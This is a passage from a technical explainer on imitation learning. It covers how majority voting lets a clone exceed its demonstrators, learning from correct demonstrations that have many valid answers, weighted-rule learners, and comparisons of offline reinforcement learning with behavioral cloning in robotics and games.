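An answer can win a vote without a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2, an early language model, on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. In one experiment, each expert had 20% of the facts right, and the errors were random and independent. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at τ = 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

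For a typical question in this experiment, the right answer gets 20% of the votes (C* = 5), but it still wins because the wrong votes are scattered over many alternatives. The general guarantee ends at C* = 2, but voting can succeed at higher values if the errors do not coincide.

Choosing moves by majority vote makes matters worse when most players make the same mistake. If 60% of players make it, a clone that copies the recorded move frequencies will make it 60% of the time, while one that always plays the most common move will make it every time.

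Chess players do seem to share some tendencies of this kind. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with Leela, another chess engine, and compared their recommendations in positions where they disagreed. Human players have known biases, such as favouring advances over retreats, and Maia's moves seemed to show most of those examined. A bias is not necessarily a mistake in any given position, but this suggests that the vote does not remove habits most players share.

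Selecting better players does not always help. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that in several positions that occur frequently online, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Raising the minimum rating would move the vote towards the blunder in these positions, though the blunder need not be the most common move.

### Other ways to exceed the demonstrators

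Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways for an imitator to exceed its sources. The first, which they call skill selection, requires people to speak more often about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On an even mixture of questions, each scores 60%. If each also writes 90% of the recorded answers in their own field, a clone that copies the recorded frequencies scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84%. It beats both at τ = 1 because the two are no longer equally likely to have answered a given question.

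Skill selection can also correct a shared misconception. If nine people in ten believe the same falsehood, but the tenth knows the truth and writes twenty times as much on the subject as each of the others, accurate text outweighs inaccurate text by 20 to 9.

In the corresponding experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional world into 5,000 areas and gave each expert only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew, and became nearly perfect with enough experts. However, the simulated errors, as described, were still random substitutions, so the experiment tests the effect of specialisation more directly than that of shared misconceptions.

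The second way, skill generalisation, concerns questions that no single source could answer. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, while the question asks for the birthplace of the company's founder. Voting over recorded answers cannot help because nobody has recorded one. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter language model on single facts from all the experts and 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. It answered 34% of the new two-step questions correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that guessed from simple associations between words. When the model wrote out the intermediate answer first, accuracy rose above 60%.

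Zhang and colleagues cannot show that the chess result involves this kind of combination. They caution that it shows low-temperature sampling removing errors and is not evidence that such sampling produces new abstract reasoning.

### Tasks that need randomness

In the decision problems that Rashidinejad and colleagues study, there is always an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, so a learner can act optimally without choosing at random. But that action may not be the one the demonstrators took most often. For example, the lander pilots described earlier succeeded by pulsing their engine, and a majority vote over their actions turned the pulses into continuous thrust.

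Any fixed action can be a mistake against an opponent who adapts. Suppose the recorded players of rock-paper-scissors chose rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each. A clone that always picks the most common action plays rock in every round and loses to anyone who notices. Copying the frequencies instead gives an opponent only a small advantage, because the best reply is to play paper every time, which wins 34% of rounds and loses 33%.

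In chess, both players have complete information about the game, so perfect play never requires randomness. But an opponent who finds one winning line against an imperfect player can repeat it if that player always makes the same move in the same position. When Badanin tested two networks against each other, both always played their most likely move, so games with the same settings would have been identical. Badanin therefore started the games from a range of standard openings. Stockfish does not study its opponents between games, so a person who did might score better against a low-temperature ChessFormer than its rating suggests.

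## Questions with many correct answers

A learner trained on weak chess players' games has to separate good moves from bad ones. That difficulty disappears when every recorded answer is correct, but Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a learner trained on such data by maximum likelihood can still get almost every new question wrong.

In the basic setting, a demonstrator gives one correct answer to each of a set of questions. The learner then faces new questions from the same source, and any correct answer receives full reward. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions, counting differences in wording, but the learner sees only one of them. Each question is a state and each complete answer is a single action, so a run lasts one step and copying errors cannot compound. The demonstrator's policy is optimal, and the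 data match it exactly (C* = 1).

The earlier limit on how often a clone meets an unrecorded state, |S|/N, is too loose to be useful if there are far more possible questions than demonstrations. If nearly every test question is new, the learner needs an assumption about how the answers to different questions are related.

### Assumptions about the demonstrator and about correctness

One option is to assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known class. Joshi and colleagues call this the demonstrator-class assumption. Maximum likelihood then works well, for roughly the reason given earlier for a list of candidate policies. But the assumption is a strong one, since applying it to students' solutions to mathematics problems, for example, requires a model of how those students write.

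The alternative, the reward-class assumption, is that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small, known class. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way. For the students, this requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

If the demonstrator always answers correctly, the reward-class assumption is weaker than the policy-class assumption. Each policy defines a rule that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, so the list of rules is no longer than the list of policies. The demonstrator's rule accepts only correct answers, because every answer the demonstrator might give is correct. So a learner that can handle a small class of rules can also handle a small class of policies.

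The conversion does not work in the other direction, because many policies can follow the same rule. Suppose a rule accepts three answers to each of ten questions. A demonstrator who follows it can use any one, any two or all three answers to each question, which makes seven possibilities per question. That gives 7^10, or about 282 million, different policies if each policy chooses evenly among the answers it uses, and infinitely many if the probabilities are unrestricted.

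In the extreme case, the class contains a single rule, which accepts every answer. A learner can then match the demonstrator's success without any data, even though no amount of data would let it reproduce the demonstrator's habits on unseen questions.

### How maximum likelihood fails on correct data

Suppose a publisher wants a program to choose between British spelling (answer 0) and American spelling (answer 1) for each word. There are two possible style guides, one that accepts only British spelling and one that accepts both. The publisher uses the British-only guide, so every demonstration is a 0.

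The natural form of maximum likelihood searches all policies that follow one of the two guides. It selects British spelling for words in the training data, but the likelihood does not depend on how a policy spells other words. A policy that uses British spelling for the words in the training data and American spelling for all others therefore has the highest possible likelihood. The permissive guide allows this policy, and no British demonstration can rule that guide out.

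With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely words, such a policy is right at most 1% of the time. Joshi and colleagues show that the same can happen with any number of demonstrations if the pool of questions is large enough. However, a policy that always uses British spelling has the same likelihood, so their theorem shows only that some policies that maximise likelihood fail.

One repair is to allow only one policy per rule, the one that chooses evenly among the answers the rule accepts. This works for the two style guides. The British-only policy gives each demonstration probability 1 and the permissive policy gives it 1/2, so maximum likelihood correctly picks the British-only policy.

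Joshi and colleagues then show that the repair can fail too. Suppose there is one question and two possible rules, one accepting 100 answers and the other 101, with only one answer in common. The rule with 101 answers is the true one, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. A policy that chooses evenly among the accepted answers gives the shared answer with probability 1/100 under the first rule and 1/101 under the second. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the policy for the first rule, which is right only 1% of the time because its other 99 answers are all wrong.

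More data strengthen the wrong conclusion here. After 1,000 demonstrations, the likelihood of the wrong policy is about 21,000 times that of the other. Lowering the temperature, which helped the chess networks, would not help either, because all 100 answers are equally likely. The failure arises because neither policy describes a demonstrator who always gives the same answer. A clone that just memorised that answer would be right every time.

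### A vote among the rules

A learner can also choose its answer by a vote among candidate rules, rather than among recorded moves as in the chess example. It discards any rule that rejects a demonstration, then gives the answer that the most remaining rules accept. This learner gets both counterexamples right without any data, since both style guides allow British spelling and both lists contain the shared answer.

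In other cases it learns slowly. Suppose the publisher might be using any of four guides. The true one still accepts only British spelling. Guide 1 requires "color" but accepts both spellings of every other word. Guide 2 does the same with "center", and guide 3 with "traveled". For each of these three words in turn, the learner chooses a spelling and then sees the demonstrator's. The learner breaks ties in favor of American spelling.

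For the first word, three guides accept "colour" and three accept "color", so the learner writes "color", which is wrong. The demonstration eliminates guide 1. For the second word, two of the remaining guides accept each spelling, and the learner is wrong again. For the third word, one remaining guide accepts each spelling, and the learner is wrong again, so it makes three mistakes with four guides.

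The learner's number of mistakes is at most the number of rules minus one. The true rule is never eliminated, so any answer that satisfies every remaining rule is correct, and the vote would choose such an answer if one existed. Whenever the learner is wrong, therefore, no answer satisfies all the remaining rules, so the demonstrated answer must violate at least one of them and eliminate it.

The vote would work far better if each rule accepted only one answer per question. Whenever a wrong answer won, at least half of the remaining rules would be inconsistent with the demonstration, and the learner would discard them all. When a question has several correct answers, the learner may keep a rule that voted for the wrong answer, because the rule may also accept the demonstrated one. For example, Guides 2 and 3 both accept "color", but they also accept the demonstrator's "colour".

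*Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that a single demonstration is consistent with several different sets of correct answers, so the learner cannot confirm its own mistakes and use them to discard rules. If the demonstrator listed every acceptable spelling, the first word would show whether the British-only guide applies, because only that guide accepts "colour" and rejects "color".

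Joshi and colleagues construct a similar class that does not rely on ties, in which two rules contradict the correct answer to each question. With a million rules in the class, the majority vote can make 499,999 mistakes.

### Raising the weight of outvoted rules

Joshi and colleagues reduce this to 19 mistakes by changing how the rules are weighted. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the learner gives the answer whose supporting rules have the largest total weight. After each demonstration, it updates the weights as follows:

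- A rule that rejects the demonstration drops to zero.
- A rule that accepts both the demonstration and the learner's answer keeps its weight.
- A rule that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer doubles its weight.

With the four style guides, the learner now makes one mistake instead of three:

| Word | Weights before answering (British-only guide, then guides 1, 2, 3) | Weight for British | Weight for American | Learner's choice |
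|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | American, wrong |
| centre | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | British, right |
| travelled | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | British, right |

After the first word, the learner doubles the weight of the British-only guide because that guide accepts "colour" and rejects the learner's "color". The learner does this without knowing that "color" was wrong. If guide 3 had been the true one, "color" would have been correct and the doubling unjustified. The proof shows why the learner can tolerate such doublings.

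Consider one round. Let a be the total weight of the rules that accept only the demonstration, b the weight of those that accept only the learner's answer, and c the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so b + c is at least a + c, and b is at least a. The update removes b and doubles a, which leaves

new total = 2a + c ≤ a + b + c ≤ old total

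The total weight therefore never grows. It starts at |R|, the number of rules in the class.

Every demonstration is correct under the true rule, so that rule's weight never drops to zero. The weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake, because the learner's answer is wrong under the true rule. After M mistakes, the weight is therefore at least 2^M. It cannot exceed the total weight, which is at most |R|, so 2^M ≤ |R| and M is at most log2 |R|. The learner makes at most 2 mistakes with four rules and at most 19 with a million.

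The difference matters more for larger classes. If ten 32-bit numbers specify a rule, there can be 2^320 rules. The weight-update learner makes at most 320 mistakes on such a class, while a limit proportional to the number of rules is too large to be useful.

The learner can answer correctly without finding out which rule is true. In the original example with two guides, the British-only guide and the permissive one keep equal weights forever because British demonstrations fit both. But the learner writes British spelling every time, since both guides accept it. Joshi and colleagues contrast this approach with inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to recover the reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. They argue that demonstrations alone may not contain enough information to recover that reward.

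To learn from a fixed dataset, the method goes through the demonstrations once and saves a copy of the weights before each one. It then answers each test question with a randomly chosen copy. Because each copy is saved before the method uses the next demonstration's answer, the average error rate over the copies is, in expectation, at most log2 |R| divided by the number of demonstrations. With a million rules and 2,000 demonstrations, that is below 1%. The demonstrations can come from many people with different habits, as long as every answer is correct and the questions are drawn independently from the same source.

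### Mistakes in the demonstrations

One wrong demonstration can make this learner fail, because it permanently reduces the true rule's weight to zero. For imperfect demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues use gentler updates, with a step size γ between 0 and 1. When rules either accept or reject an answer, the learner multiplies a rule's weight by 1 − γ if the rule rejects the demonstration and by 1 + γ if it rejects the learner's answer. At γ = 0.5, one wrong demonstration halves the true rule's weight instead of reducing it to zero.

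The learner's guarantee then depends on how often the demonstrator is wrong:

learner's mistakes ≤ (1 + 2γ) × demonstrator's mistakes + log2 |R| / γ

A small γ keeps the learner close to the demonstrator but makes it slower to settle on good rules. With a million rules, a demonstrator who is wrong on 5% of questions, and the best choice of γ, the learner's error rate is at most 7.8% after 10,000 questions and 5.9% after 100,000. Ten times as much data shrinks the gap between this limit and the demonstrator's error rate by a factor of only about three, compared with ten when the demonstrator is perfect. Choosing γ well also requires some idea of the demonstrator's error rate.

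Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published a similar method for tasks with many steps in 2007. Joshi and colleagues say the 2007 method already gives the slower of these two rates. Their own new method goes through the data only once and learns faster when the demonstrator is good.

All of this assumes that the class contains the true rule. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) drop this assumption in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*. They compare the learner's mistakes with the number of questions on which the best rule in the class gets the set of correct answers wrong. For one class of three rules, a learner that sees a single correct answer per question can make more mistakes than this benchmark, and the excess can grow in proportion to the number of questions. If the class did contain the true rule, a good learner would make at most one mistake.

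If the learner also receives feedback on whether its own answer was correct, the gap grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions. If it receives the full set of correct answers, the gap for the same three rules stays below a constant.

Pour and colleagues also object that, in this situation, Joshi and colleagues score learners against the rule that accepts the most demonstrations, which may also accept many wrong answers. The objection is fair if no rule in the class is right, but not if one is, because the guarantee above holds for every rule in the class, including the right one.

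### Returning more than one answer

Many programs can offer several answers to a question and let the user, or an automatic test, pick the one that works. Evaluators using pass@k count a question as solved if at least one of k answers is correct. When the demonstrator is perfect, Joshi and colleagues lower the limit on mistakes from log₂ |R| to logₖ₊₁ |R|. For a million rules, nine answers per question reduce the limit from 19 mistakes to 6.

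Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, find that letting the learner give several answers helps more when the demonstrator is imperfect. The training data still contain one demonstration per question, and the learner's best answer is compared with the demonstrator's single answer. If ε is the largest acceptable shortfall, the number of demonstrations needed grows as 1/ε² in the worst case when the learner gives one answer, but only as 1/ε when it gives two or more, however poor the demonstrator is.

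In one example, a question has two possible answers, only one of which is right, and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner limited to one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the more common answer with 95% confidence. If the demonstrator is right only 50.2% of the time, the learner needs about 170,000. A learner that can return two answers needs no demonstrations, because it can give both and one of them is always right.

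In general, the learner still has to find out which answers to include. For a million rules, a shortfall of one percentage point and 95% confidence, Chakraborty and Ma's guarantee requires about 7,000 demonstrations if the learner gives two answers and 2,800 if it gives ten. Their method picks answers one at a time. Each time, it chooses the answer that satisfies the rules with the greatest total weight, counting only rules that no earlier answer satisfied. The method never sets a rule's weight to zero and does not need to be adjusted to the demonstrator's quality.

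In a stricter test, one learned policy must match the demonstrator under every rule in the class simultaneously, which makes sense if several definitions of a good answer are plausible. The 1/ε rate still holds, but increasing k may not further reduce the number of samples needed when the required accuracy is high.

Part of the benefit comes from holding the learner to an easier standard, since it gets several attempts and the demonstrator gets one. That part is real when answers are easy to check, as with a program that either passes its tests or does not. Some of it will be lost when someone has to choose among the answers without a reliable check. Chakraborty and Ma do not establish how large that loss is.

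### How far this applies to fine-tuned language models

Joshi and colleagues have in mind supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on prompts paired with good written answers, usually by maximum likelihood. Users judge the model by whether its answers are good, and seldom care whether they match the writers' distribution of answers. The theory fits this goal well, but Joshi and colleagues report no experiments, and their counterexamples leave out much of what happens in a neural network.

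The spelling example treats every word as unrelated to the others. A network uses the same parameters for all words, so after 1,000 British spellings it would probably use British spelling for the next word too. To behave like the failing policy, it would have to treat recorded and unrecorded words differently. The theorem is better read as a statement about the training objective, maximum likelihood, which does not determine the answers to new questions. Whether a network answers those correctly depends on its design, its earlier training and the procedure used to fit it.

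The example with 100 and 101 answers is also artificial, because it forces the model to spread its probability evenly. A fine-tuned network could learn to give the shared answer almost every time. But the underlying cause is that the model cannot represent the demonstrators exactly, which is fairly common. Suppose one candidate model imitates the writers' phrasing closely, solves 80% of the problems, and gives each recorded answer a probability of one in a thousand. Another solves every problem in its own style and gives each recorded answer a probability of one in a million. Maximum likelihood selects the first model, although the second solves more problems. A large enough network might learn both the phrasing and the mathematics, which would remove the conflict.

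The guarantees also don't explain why fine-tuning works as well as it does. For a network with a billion 32-bit parameters, the limit that Joshi and colleagues give for maximum likelihood is uninformative unless there are more than 100 billion demonstrations. The limit for their own learner is no better if the class of rules consists of networks of the same size. Developers fine-tune successfully on far less data, so some other property of these networks must be responsible.

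The weight-update learner is also impractical at this scale because a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, so its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues expect that approximations are possible, but leave open which class of rules to use and how to build one from a pretrained model, which starts as a policy for producing text rather than evaluating answers.

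## Noisy robot and game data compared with expert data

Unlike perfect demonstrations, a log that contains mistakes shows what happens after them. If its rewards are correct, offline reinforcement learning can learn from it which actions to avoid. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examines when this benefit outweighs the lower quality of the data. It compares offline reinforcement learning with behavioral cloning on the same expert data, and then compares offline reinforcement learning on noisy data with cloning on an equal amount of expert data.

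### Few states where the exact action matters

A robot crossing a wide hall can head in many directions and still reach the far door, but only one heading gets it through the doorway. Kumar and colleagues call a state like the doorway critical. In a non-critical state, a large set of actions barely reduces the eventual reward, and the remaining actions reduce it clearly more.

Behavioral cloning trains a policy to reproduce the expert's choices in the hall and at the doorway, including arbitrary details of how the expert crossed the hall. A learner that uses rewards has an advantage in the hall, though not at the doorway, because it only has to rule out the clearly bad directions. This takes little data because the differences in value are large.

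Kumar and colleagues prove that offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as cloning on near-expert data if only about one step in every H is critical, where H is the effective length of the task. The proof assumes that each state appears in the log as often as it does under the optimal policy, and that every action is recorded several times in every state. Real expert logs rarely meet the second assumption, since experts seldom try bad actions. The proof also does not apply to tasks such as following a narrow path along a cliff, where every state is critical.

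### Joining parts of two poor runs

Rewards also let a learner combine parts of different runs. Suppose the log of the robot and the stairwell contains two runs, and in both the robot passes the same pillar, facing the same way. The rewards are +1 for reaching the dock, −1 for falling and −0.01 for any other step.

| Run | West door to pillar | After the pillar | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 4 steps | falls on the next step | −1.04 |
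| Second recording | 60 steps, the long way round | 4 steps to the dock | 0.37 |
| Joined, never recorded | 4 steps | 4 steps to the dock | 0.93 |

Offline reinforcement learning works backwards from the ends of the runs. At the pillar, the step towards the stairwell is worth −1 and the route to the dock is worth 0.97, so the pillar is worth 0.97 to a robot that chooses well. From the west door, the short route is then worth 0.97 − 0.04 = 0.93, and the long one 0.37. A clone that copies the recorded frequencies takes each branch half the time and averages about −0.34, just as the recordings do. (A pessimistic learner would want more than one trial of each action, unless it knew that the world was deterministic.)

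One round of improvement is not always enough. Suppose that the robot falls at the pillar in nine out of ten recorded runs, and that it can also drive from the west door to a second charger for a return of 0.2. The average return from the pillar in the recordings is −0.80, so a learner that relies on this average drives to the second charger. To learn that the short route is better, it must first correct the choice at the pillar and then recalculate the pillar's value. Kumar and colleagues prove, for one common family of policies, that repeated improvement can be much better than a single round when the task is long and the recorded behaviour is poor but covers what a good policy does.

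### What the guarantees require

The theorems cover tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, in which no run can earn more than 1 in total. A task that pays 1 for success and 0 for failure qualifies. H is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.99 gives H = 100, and N is the number of recorded steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

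cloning: (C* − 1)H/2 + |S|H/N

pessimistic offline reinforcement learning: √(C*|S|H/N) + C*|S|H/N

The first term in the limit for cloning does not contain N, because more data only make the clone a more faithful copy of imperfect behaviour. With H = 100, 100 states and a million recorded steps, the limits on loss with perfect data (C* = 1) are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for reinforcement learning. At C* = 1.01, the limit for cloning rises to 0.51, while the limit for reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. These are worst-case limits, so an actual clone may lose far less than 0.51.

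With perfect data, using rewards cannot improve on |S|H/N in the worst case, because the log contains no rewards for unrecorded states either. But C* can exceed 1 even when the expert is flawless, for example if the robot starts from a different door at test time than in the demonstrations.

For noisy data, Kumar and colleagues add a coverage condition. If the optimal policy spends at least a fraction b/H of its time on a state-action pair, that pair must make up at least a fraction b of the log. The log must therefore contain the optimal policy's rarer situations far more often than that policy meets them. Under this condition, the limit for offline reinforcement learning can grow as √H, while the limit for cloning expert data grows as H. Making a task four times as long then doubles the first limit and quadruples the second.

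The √H result describes how the limit on loss grows with the length of the task, but it does not guarantee a good policy. The value of b that produces it makes the limit about √H, although no policy can lose more than 1. Other values of b give usable limits. With H = 100, a million steps, b = 0.01 and C* = 5, the limit for a task with 10,000 states is about 0.26 for noisy data and 1 for cloning expert data. With 100 states, the limits are 0.21 for noisy data and 0.01 for cloning, so cloning has the better guarantee. The case for noisy data therefore depends on the number of states as well as the length of the task.

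### Results on grids, robots and games

Kumar and colleagues first tested the theory on three 10 by 10 grids with lava, where one move in ten went in an unintended direction. One grid had a single critical state per run, another had three, and in the third every state was critical. Cloning did best on data from the optimal policy. When the recorded runs began from different squares than the test runs, offline reinforcement learning did much better than cloning, and its advantage grew as the experimenters mixed in data from a random policy.

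The larger tests used CQL (conservative Q-learning), a pessimistic algorithm. In three of them, a simulated arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. In two of those three, it first had to clear an obstruction. Each dataset contained 5,000 runs. A scripted controller produced the expert data, and the experimenters removed every failed run. A noisier version of the script produced the other data, and it opened and closed drawers successfully only 40% to 50% of the time.

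| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The clone learned only from successful runs, yet it failed at least two-thirds of the time. This suggests that its own copying errors limited its performance. Noisy data help with this problem because they show what happens after an error.

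In seven Atari games, the expert data were the last million steps from an agent's training. For the noisy data, the experimenters replaced half of these with steps from early in training. With either dataset, CQL beat a policy cloned from the expert data in every game except Pong and Q*bert. On the noisy data, CQL's normalised scores were 157.5 in Asterix and 125.0 in Seaquest, compared with 41.1 and 63.2 for the expert clone. A method that performs only one round of improvement scored 29.8 and 22.5 on the same noisy data. CQL trained on the noisy data lost to the clone by 94.5 to 109.8 in Pong and 88.7 to 121.5 in Q*bert.

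The maze results were mixed. A simulated four-legged robot, trained on expert runs through a large maze, succeeded 4.8% of the time with cloning and never with CQL. In a medium maze the methods were about equal, at 53.2% and 55.9%. When the expert runs began from many places, CQL led 67.0% to 55.2% in the medium maze. With human demonstrations for a simulated hand, CQL did better at hammering (78.1% to 71.0%), cloning did better at opening a door (86.3% to 79.1%), and the two were level at twirling a pen. Neither method succeeded at picking up and moving a ball. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the gaps on the hand tasks are no larger than the variation between runs.

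CQL's lead on expert data depended on careful tuning, which Kumar and colleagues did without extra trials in the environment. Before tuning, CQL scored 20.0% on the task that starts by closing a drawer, close to the clone's 17.4%. The comparison also favored the clone in one way, because its scores come from the best version the experimenters found during training.

Noisy data are easy to collect when a script can generate them in simulation. On a real robot, *Physical AI* points out, each attempt takes time, equipment and often human supervision, and a failure can damage something. Kumar and colleagues suggest a source that takes less work, the runs that engineers already make when they test a cloned policy.

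### Why a study of human demonstrations favoured cloning

A year earlier, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had reached a less favourable conclusion about offline reinforcement learning in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. They used their benchmark, robomimic, to compare six algorithms on simulated robot arms. The data came from people steering the arms remotely and from a reinforcement learning agent at various stages of its training. The table gives success rates for plain cloning, cloning with a network that remembers recent observations, and two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, BCQ and CQL.

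| Task and data source | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, machine data | 65.3% | 70.7% | 91.3% | 64.0% |
| Move a can, machine data | 64.7% | 68.7% | 75.3% | 1.3% |
| Move a can, six people | 86.0% | 100.0% | 62.7% | 22.0% |
| Fit a nut on a rod, six people | 52.7% | 78.0% | 14.0% | 0.7% |
| Move a can, paired successes and failures | 64.0% | 70.0% | 44.7% | 6.0% |

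In the last row, the offline reinforcement learning methods BCQ and CQL did worse than behavioral cloning trained on both successes and failures, although the data should have suited them. From each of 100 starting positions, one person recorded a success and a failure in which the can landed outside the bin, so the rewards identified the bad runs.

Memory is part of the explanation. People act on things that the current observation leaves out, such as what they were doing a moment ago, so their actions are hard to predict with a network that sees only the present. Adding 100 nut-fitting demonstrations by inexperienced operators to 100 by experienced ones lowered plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised cloning with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. One possible reason is that recent movements show which kind of operator is acting. But plain cloning, which has no memory, also beat BCQ on nearly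 all the human data, so something else must have hurt the offline algorithms.

Coverage is a likely explanation for the gap. The human datasets held 200 or 300 demonstrations, while Kumar and colleagues used 5,000 runs for each drawer task. An agent in training also tries many different actions, which helps an algorithm compare their values, whereas the less skilled people in robomimic were mostly slower than the skilled ones. Tuning may account for some of the gap, although Mandlekar and colleagues examined the settings of BCQ and CQL.

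The two studies' results on human data disagree less than their headline conclusions. The large gains that Kumar and colleagues report come from data generated by scripts and game-playing agents. On human recordings of hand tasks, their tuned algorithm performed about as well as cloning. Running that algorithm with the same tuning on the robomimic recordings would be a more direct test. Researchers still use these recordings to evaluate new offline methods; *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, uses 900 demonstrations from the six operators.

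### Filtering runs by their return

Filtered cloning is a simpler way to use rewards. It copies only the runs with the highest returns, perhaps the top tenth. This can lower C*, but keeping a tenth of the data makes the |S|H/N term ten times as large. If all the data are already optimal, filtering only does harm. Filtered cloning also cannot combine parts of different runs. Given the two runs past the pillar, it keeps the second and copies the long way round.

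Return conditioning trains on every run and gives the policy each run's return as an extra input. At test time, the operator specifies a high return, and the policy chooses the actions that went with such returns in the training data. Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

Both methods can favor actions that succeeded only by luck. In the earlier choice between a steady reward of 1/2 and a gamble that yields 1 a quarter of the time, every recorded return of 1 came from the gamble. A policy that copies only those trials, or is conditioned on a return of 1, will always gamble and average 1/4. More data would correct a learner that averages each action's outcomes, but here it only adds more lucky gambles. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives a similar example with three actions, where return-conditioned policies fail even with infinite data. It also shows that such policies can reliably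 reach only goals that do not depend on chance in the environment.

### Robots that learn from their own failures

Advantage labels reduce the role of luck by comparing what happened after an action with the average outcome from the same situation. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *π*0.6* to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, which measured all the results below itself.

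The method, RECAP, trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. Suppose it predicts 100 remaining steps, and after ten more steps it predicts 80. The robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction, so the advantage is +10. If the second prediction is 110, the advantage is −20. RECAP then gives each action the text label "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task.

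The robot's policy trains on all the actions and their labels, and at test time engineers give it the positive label. The policy can therefore learn from failed runs, which may contain some good actions, without imitating their worst parts. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder badly much earlier. The label should mark the grip as the mistake. A label can still be wrong if the robot was lucky or unlucky during the measured steps, because the calculation uses what actually happened in them.

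The robots then attempt the task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. RECAP labels every correction as positive, on the assumption that the person acted well. The engineers add the new runs to the data and retrain both networks. Each round of training is offline, but the data no longer come from a single fixed log.

Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations, adding the robots' own runs and the corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on folding varied laundry and making espresso. In a simpler folding task, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without corrections, raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, the shirt began in a position that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, and the collar had to end up facing upwards. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot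 succeeded 97% of the time.

Amin and colleagues also tried advantage-weighted regression, which they describe as a kind of filtered imitation because it gives little or no weight to much of the data. On the simpler folding task, with the same robot data as RECAP, it reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly. Training still required demonstrations, beginning with tens of thousands of hours of them. People also had to judge the outcomes and reset the scene between attempts.

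The company's successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), is a single model trained for many tasks. Its training data also include failed runs, poor demonstrations and the earlier model's practice runs. During training, the model's written prompt gives each run's length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake in the current segment. People supply the scores and mark the mistakes. At test time, engineers ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recorded range.

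The company reports that this model performs about as well as the earlier specialists on their own tasks, and completes more laundry and boxes per hour. Labeling a whole run carries some of the risk of return conditioning, since a run may be fast only because the shirt was easy to fold. Even so, a version trained without the labels did worse on every task in the comparison, as did a version trained without any of the robots' own runs. The second test does not isolate the value of failures, because the excluded runs also included the specialists' successes.

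## A few expert demonstrations and a large mixed dataset

The robots in the last section could learn from failures because each run came with a reward, an advantage label or a quality score. Many logs have none of these. For example, a building manager might have five robot runs by a careful driver and a thousand by whoever was on shift. The five runs show what the manager wants, and this section covers what a robot can also learn from the other thousand.

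The five runs cover a narrow range of situations, which may matter more than their small number. A careful driver's runs contain no example of backing away from the stairwell, and more runs by the same driver would mostly cover the same squares.

### How clean expert data can fail

The earlier limits on compounding error depend on how often the clone's action differs from the expert's. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, that count is useless, because a clone that is off by a thousandth of a degree differs at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that these tiny differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, under conditions that look harmless.

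Their main result assumes a system that is stable both without control and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of a disturbance decays exponentially. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so it takes similar actions in nearby states. The learner has only expert runs and does not know the dynamics, the rule that determines the next state. It must return a smooth policy with no memory, and any noise in the policy must be the same in every state. For some tasks of this kind, the error when the policy runs is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The result also applies to offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward.

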